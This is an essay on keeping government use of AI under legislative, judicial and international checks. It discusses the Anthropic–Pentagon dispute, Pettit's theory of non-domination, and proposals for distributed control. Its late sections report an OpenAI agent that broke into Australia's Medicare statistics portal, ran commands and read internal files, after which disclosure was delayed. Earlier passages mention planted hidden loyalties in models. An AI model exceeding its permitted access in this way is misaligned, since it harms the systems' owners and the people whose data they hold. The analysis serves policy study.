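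Records can reveal abuses that nobody had a chance to stop. If a system logs every search and every order, a court could discover that a police chief looked up only journalists before issuing fines. Someone outside the executive has to keep a copy, or the government could delete incriminating entries. Courts can protect real secrets by using sealed hearings and judges with security clearance. Keeping records hardly slows anything down, but a full log of military orders would be valuable to a hostile state, and a log of searches contains private information about the people searched for.

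The executive can weaken this check by classifying records, delaying their release or losing them. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* describes a dispute over the records of a Pentagon project. The department had promised to keep them, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered it to do so because there was no way to verify the promise. The same outlet reports that President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to work with it on their answers. If AI developers hold the records of what agencies do with their systems, an instruction like this gives the president a chance to influence what legislators learn.

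### Buying AI and sharing it out

A government can require these safeguards in its contracts. A law could bar agencies from buying an AI system for police or military use unless it keeps tamper-proof records, refuses a listed set of orders and has passed an independent test for hidden loyalties. This would narrow the choice of suppliers and delay purchases, perhaps while a rival country buys systems without requiring these safeguards.

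If a minister makes the rule, the next minister can withdraw or reverse it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the Pentagon in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause stops suppliers from adding their own limits. A statute is safer because the executive can't change it without the legislature.

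Access to comparable AI would help the other branches of government keep up with the executive. Suppose a committee with six staff asks for the records of a surveillance programme and receives 200,000 pages. Without AI, they may never find the important one. A law could entitle courts, legislators and opposition parties to the same models as the executive, from the same day. But a hostile majority could cut the funding, and the developer could withdraw its service. 80,000 Hours also warns that spreading powerful capabilities widely is risky. A restricted version may be enough for the committee, which needs a system that can read and analyse documents but doesn't need one that can hack into power stations.

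Splitting supply among several developers would protect the government from any one of them. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in her company's model would control only part of the army, and models trained by different companies are less likely to all obey the same illegal order. But the software would cost more, the systems might work badly together, and spies would have more companies to attack. The government can also undo the split by giving all its business to the most obliging supplier. Even if it keeps several suppliers, it can more easily ignore one that objects, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

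### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI system, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision, and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute later centred on these two limits. Judge Rita Lin found in the district court's order that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

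In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the Pentagon disagreed.

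Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

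Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

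The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, had denied it a chance to respond, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes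 to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

The majority could uphold Anthropic's exclusion without saying that Lin had misread her statute, because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, from 2018, covers risks from "any person", while the first refers to an "adversary". The majority did disagree with Lin about motive, holding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before acting had done no harm.

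The law firm Steptoe summarises the majority's evidence in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin, it had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and the majority thought this fear reasonable even if nobody at Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malice.

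On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

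The full court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which would be much broader restrictions than the two in Lin's account.

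### May a supplier set limits?

The government's best argument is that elected officials, rather than an unelected executive such as Amodei, should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid autonomous weapons. If Anthropic may rule out two uses today, another company may refuse to let its AI defend an ally whose government its founder dislikes. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company for permission if it needed an exception, but a commander should not have to do that in the middle of an attack.

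The government can also argue that it must trust whoever trains a model, because testing cannot reveal everything the model might do. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The limits of testing are a good reason for caution about every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

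Anthropic's best argument starts from the fact that it declined to sell a product for two purposes, explained why it thought the product unsuitable for them, and offered to help its customer leave, but did not try to command anyone. A government that can ruin a company for this can get almost any limit removed without asking Congress. Other suppliers will learn from the example, as the shopkeepers learned not to criticise the minister who renewed their licences. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies said the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

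These arguments are compatible up to a point. A company may insist on conditions when it sells a product, and a government may decline to buy on those terms. But the government goes too far when it tries to stop third parties from dealing with the company, because Claude poses no danger to a weapons system if a contractor uses it only for unrelated office work. Hegseth's announcement in February went too far in this way. The exclusion that remains in force is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier, although it also binds contractors and carries a damaging label.

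Anthropic's complaint of "virtually unchecked power" is somewhat exaggerated in Pettit's terms, because the secretary must give written reasons and a court can reject them if they are unreasonable. But judicial review is a weak check if judges read ambiguous wording in the government's favour and excuse the secretary for skipping required steps. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

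The Americans who might be surveilled had the most at stake, but they were not parties to the case. On Pettit's account, a company's rights depend on people's interests, so Anthropic's limits matter here mainly because they might have protected these people. The limits were a poor protection because Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping to them, people under surveillance could not enforce the contract, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI soon signed a contract and claimed to have secured the same safeguards. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

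A statute would protect people better than either company's contract. If Congress banned mass surveillance by AI and gave a court access to the records, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would then be much less worrying, because it would not allow such surveillance.

### Allies or rivals?

A developer and a government can check each other as long as each needs the other and can still refuse. Anthropic could afford to sue, and raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small company that depended on one military contract would probably have given in. The government also needed Anthropic, and while fighting it in court was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software. Freedom Bunker,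 citing CNBC, says the military also used Claude in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed.

But each side can also offer the other something at the public's expense. A government can give a developer contracts, protection from regulators and help against foreign rivals. The developer can remove the limits on its AI and share what it knows about its users. For example, a reporter might use an AI system whose developer can read her requests. The police may need a warrant to search her files, and the developer can't arrest her sources. But if the developer voluntarily hands over her requests, the police learn who her sources are without asking a judge. A law against such informal transfers would protect her more than rivalry between the government and the developer, because the two can always make a deal.

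Some people think the state should take over AI development altogether. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the dispute that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quotes him in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* and argues that even a responsible company exists to make products and profits, whereas a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them. Wroe thinks a small lead could grow until one company, or a few, held an unacceptable amount of power. He thinks governments cannot remain just customers and occasional regulators of such a technology, but he leaves open what new kind of partnership should replace this.

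Nationalisation would end the private owners' power over users. Legislators could set the developer's budget and question its managers, and nobody would have a share price to protect. But the same government would then build the system, write its rules and use it. A publicly owned Anthropic could hardly have sued the Pentagon, and Trump might have replaced Amodei. Staff could still resign or talk to the press, but there would be fewer other developers to hire them. Nationalisation would therefore help most where voters and courts already control the state well, but it would also make it easier for a president to escape that control.

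A close partnership could be worse than either arrangement. The government could get the model without limits while the company kept its profits and commercial secrecy. Officials could blame the company for mistakes, and the company could claim it was only following orders. Hegseth's threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have produced something close to this, since Anthropic would have remained private but lost its right to refuse. To be tolerable, a partnership would need published terms, records open to the legislature, and a court that could hear complaints from people harmed by either partner.

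### A design with several centres

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose spreading power over AI among several centres, on the model of a federal constitution. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, physical, the authority to make decisions, and influence over what people know and over the stories they believe. An institution can be weak in one and strong in another, so a balance in formal authority may hide an imbalance in knowledge. Bullock and colleagues likewise want institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. Neither proposal is a ready-made plan for a police force or an army, but the checks above suggest one way to build it:

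- The legislature decides by law what government AI may do, and which uses need outside approval.
- At least two developers supply the models. They cannot change a model once the government has installed it.
- A testing agency that answers to the legislature examines each model before use, and regularly confirms that the installed copy is the one it approved.
- The executive directs everyday use.
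- A court with security clearance must approve force or bulk surveillance at home. It receives the records directly.
- Regional governments run their own police systems, so the national executive cannot direct all of them.

Under this design, when the president tries to have his opponents arrested, the system first requests warrants, and the duty judge refuses them. The president then orders the agency to install a more obedient model, but the agency needs the legislature's consent. Regional police forces do not answer to him. He might still find a few hundred loyal officers to make the arrests without the system, but he would then depend again on people who can refuse.

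Requiring approvals could make such a government too slow to defend itself. A cyberattack can spread in seconds, and a rival whose army obeys one person may act while this government is still collecting approvals. Setting different rules for different uses can reduce much of this problem. The legislature could authorise missile defence and the blocking of cyberattacks in advance, with a review afterwards. Most of what a government would do to dominate its own citizens, such as arresting an opposition candidate, can wait for a judge, so approvals can be strict at home without delaying defence against foreign attacks. The boundary between these uses will be hard to enforce because a president can describe almost anything as an emergency. Emergency powers should therefore lapse within days unless the legislature renews them, and the court should keep receiving the records throughout.

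Divided control could also be dangerous. If the regions, the army and the courts each had their own armed robots, a constitutional dispute could turn into a civil war. More copies of a powerful model would also mean more chances to steal one. The design should therefore divide the authority to use dangerous systems more widely than the systems themselves. A court can withhold its approval without having armed forces of its own, and legislators can use a model through a secure connection without holding a copy of it. Regional police would be the exception and have their own systems, which should be too weakly armed to fight the army or one another.

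Someone still has to guard the computers that everything runs on. If the army guards them, a general may be able to cut off the court and the testing agency together. Keeping backup copies in separate places, under different guards, would make this harder but would give thieves more targets. A country at serious risk of a coup might accept the added risk of theft, while one more worried about foreign spies might reasonably prefer fewer sites.

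Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can already share power. The approach would do little where one party controls the legislature, the courts and the regions, because the party's leader could tell all of them what to approve.

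## Who protects people in other countries?

Anthropic fought to keep a limit on mass surveillance in its Pentagon contract, but that limit covered only Americans. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose governments have the most influence over them. An American who objects to what these companies or governments do can vote, sue or write to a member of Congress. An Australian has no vote in either country, even though the same companies' systems may answer her questions, rank her on a waiting list for surgery or break into her government's computers.

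### A law of peoples

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends his account of freedom to relations between countries. A people, in his sense, is everyone a state rules and claims to speak for, whether or not they share a language or culture. He wants each people to have a state that does not dominate it. He also wants no outside body to dominate any people, whether a stronger state, a multinational company, a terrorist network or an international agency such as the World Bank.

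A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another very well, but it would fail the first condition because it could stop whenever it liked.

Pettit argues that the second condition protects states only for the sake of their citizens. If outsiders can prevent a state from adopting certain laws, its citizens do not fully control it, however fair their elections are. A treaty need not reduce that control, because the state can choose to accept the treaty's limits.

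Just as individuals can have only those basic liberties that everyone can exercise at once, peoples can have only those "sovereign liberties" that all peoples can exercise at once. These presumably include running public services and keeping official records secure, but they exclude attacking a neighbour, emptying shared fishing grounds and oppressing one's own members. States would have to agree on the list and enforce it through international law.

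Pettit proposes a straight-talk test for whether a people has enough protection. The people's representatives should be able to deal frankly with those of other countries and powerful companies, without having to plead or being entitled to give orders. He admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test.

### Why work through states?

A world government could regulate AI developers in every country. Pettit allows that a world state might serve freedom better, but he doesn't expect one. A state that dissolved itself would only let another take over its territory, and states are unlikely to all dissolve together. He also thinks people can cooperate for long enough to change the world only if they form organisations, and that states are the main ones available. Most states at least claim to want a world of free peoples, so those that ignore this ideal lose respect and influence. That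 loss may do little to deter a government that thinks it is about to win a race for AI.

Pettit wants states to agree on sovereign liberties and also to stop multinational companies from playing them off against one another over taxes and regulations. He wants weaker states to form their own groups, because stronger ones may have too much influence over international bodies. When a state cannot provide for its people's basic welfare, he thinks other states should help jointly until it can, since a single benefactor could make the people dependent on its goodwill. Similarly, a country whose hospitals ran on AI computing time donated by one foreign government would have good reason not to offend that government.

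### When people's own state is the problem

Protecting a state from outsiders can also protect a ruler who uses AI to hunt down his critics. Pettit thinks other states should help people oppressed by their own state, and should take in refugees. But he wants them to intervene only if they act jointly, avoid too much collateral harm, and follow standards that countries already recognise. These conditions make it harder to pass off an invasion as a rescue, but they will leave many people without help.

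In earlier work, Pettit held that only "representative" states, those fit to speak for their people, have a claim against outside domination. A state could qualify without being a democracy if it was effective and did not oppress anyone. He wrote that it "would be madness" to hold up the same protection as an ideal for oppressive states.

In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) argues that every state should count as a member of the international order. In her view, even a people under a dictator has a fundamental power to constitute its own state, and outsiders who dominate the state dominate the people with respect to that power. She also argues that domination is a continuing relationship, so the good that one use of it might do cannot justify it.

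Suppose a dictator's police rely on a surveillance system from a foreign developer, and the developer's government can have it switched off. If it does this the day before a protest, the protesters are safer. But if they later overthrow the dictator, and their new government's hospitals and courts use systems from the same developer, the foreign government can have those systems switched off too. It would still have power over the people after the dictator was gone.

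This is a strong reason not to leave a foreign government in control of the switch. The objection would be weaker if that government had only refused to let the developer sell to the dictator's police, because refusing a sale gives it much less of a lasting hold over the country. Gädeke and Pettit may also disagree less than they seem to. Gädeke notes that Pettit has since said that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised, and she does not want other countries to ignore oppression.

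### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Australia is a rich democracy and a close ally of the United States, so it should be better able than most countries to deal with an American company.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and that it found no evidence the agent had reached patients' records.

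At that point, only the portal's own security protected Australians. The threat of prosecution could hardly deter an agent that nobody had told to break in. If OpenAI did not know what the agent was doing, it was not exercising power over Australia, just as it was not exercising power over Hugging Face.

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had found the breach in a review of past tests and training runs. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a foreign government's computers that the government was unaware of, and the company alone decided whether to tell it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not disclosed it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australians could not influence the decision because they did not know OpenAI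 was making it.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI isn't to blame for all of that delay, but a message to a minister would presumably have been faster. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in person about a week before the government received formal notice.

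Once the government knew, it could complain. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and told Altman of his "extreme concern". Parliament could hold hearings, but it could not choose who came. Altman declined to appear in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon, who apologised and admitted the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and would now notify those affected immediately. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no such incidents involving Australian government websites. The committee had no obvious way to check this, since most of the evidence would be on Anthropic's own computers.

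The hearing seems to pass the straight-talk test. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and a senior executive had flown across the Pacific to apologize. But the politicians could not make OpenAI do anything, and the company can withdraw its promise to give prompt notice in future. A company may be happy to let a government speak frankly if it has little to fear from what the government does next.

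### What followed in Australia

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the government plans a regulator that could penalise developers for neglecting security, refusing independent tests or failing to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to stop an AI model from doing harm.

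None of this was law by the start of December. New legislation is expected to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" making reports mandatory, which is weaker than the headlines suggested.

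OpenAI has so far faced embarrassment but no penalty. The police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics says the agent broke no existing law, but Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked him about this.

Australians have also had to rely on their own government for the facts. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Much of what the public knows about September comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in late November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Parliament got more from the government through this request than it could demand from OpenAI.

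### Setting terms for foreign companies

Australia's plan relies mainly on its right to set terms for companies that do business there. The agent in June was an internal system that OpenAI had not released, but a law could still require any developer selling in Australia to promptly report every incident that affects Australians, wherever its computers are. A regulator could fine a company that failed to report an incident, but the regulator would depend on whistleblowers, foreign regulators or its own technicians to discover it.

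How much a country can demand also depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $300 million a year in one country, and a new law there would require a monitoring system that costs $500 million a year. The developer would do better to leave. If three such countries pass the same law, and one monitoring system satisfies all of them, leaving would cost the developer $900 million a year, so it would do better to stay and obey.

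The European Union can threaten developers with heavy fines partly because it is already a single large market. Other countries would have to coordinate, and each might be tempted to offer easier terms to attract investment. Australia wants American AI companies to invest there, and it can use its approval of new data centres to bargain with them. But a developer that dislikes the conditions may be able to build in another country. Pettit recommends that resource-rich countries combine against mining companies for much the same reason.

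A country that drives out a developer hurts its own hospitals and businesses if they depend on the developer's systems. The developer's home government may also take the developer's side. Policy experts cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) think tougher AI laws would add to the strain that Australia's ban on social media for teenagers has put on its relations with the United States.

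### Help from allies

Australia shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. On 22 June, three days after the breach, the five countries' cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software weakness and an attack on it. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) urges leaders to strengthen basic security at once. This was good advice, and a better-protected portal might have kept the agent out. But the agencies were advising potential victims and placed no duty on developers.

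The United States is the member of this alliance best able to compel OpenAI to act. If Australia relies on the United States for this, Australians' safety depends on American goodwill. A group of middle-sized countries could avoid this by pooling their markets, as in the example above, and sharing a team of inspectors. They could allow the developer to sell in their markets only if it let the inspectors into its premises, but the United States could still forbid the developer to show foreign inspectors its most advanced models.

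### Computers of their own

A country with its own data centres can run open models, so a foreign developer cannot shut down its public services by closing an account. Domestic data centres would not have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because they give a government no control over what a foreign company runs on its own machines. Data centres also need advanced chips, and the United States restricts who can buy them.

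In November 2026 the American government began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries, but a Brazilian company may also need a licence to equip a data centre in São Paulo, while an American competitor there does not. Brazil may then find it easiest to get more computing capacity by renting it from American companies, even though it wanted to depend on them less.

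The United States can fairly say that no country has a right to buy its chips and that it has security reasons for the rule. Brazil would still be less exposed to American officials if they had to apply published criteria and a refused buyer could appeal.

Several small countries could share a data centre that none could afford alone. The host could then cut off the others, so they might do better to spread the machines among several members. Sharing would not suit every country, because a domestic data centre would make a dictator less dependent on foreigners and better able to watch his people.

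### What the United States and China have agreed

An international agreement could bind developers' home governments, which no smaller country can do alone. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu as saying that the real questions were how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

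The channel will also need laws within each country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold if it happened in the United States or China, but probably not Chan's.

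Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency was vaguer, saying Xi had called on the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account mentions inspections or a penalty, so each country can abandon the commitment when it likes. Even if both keep it, they could arguably satisfy it by having a human approve whatever the system recommends.

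People elsewhere would benefit if the channel stopped an accident from turning into a war between the two strongest military powers. But their governments are not part of the dialogue, and nothing announced so far obliges either country to warn a third one. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. China's foreign ministry says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give smaller countries a say, though China and the United States can each veto UN Security Council decisions. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

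Smaller countries may still benefit if the channel leads the United States to require prompt reports from its developers. If such a law had existed in August, American officials could have known about the Medicare breach within days. Australia would still have needed its own agreement requiring them to pass the warning on.
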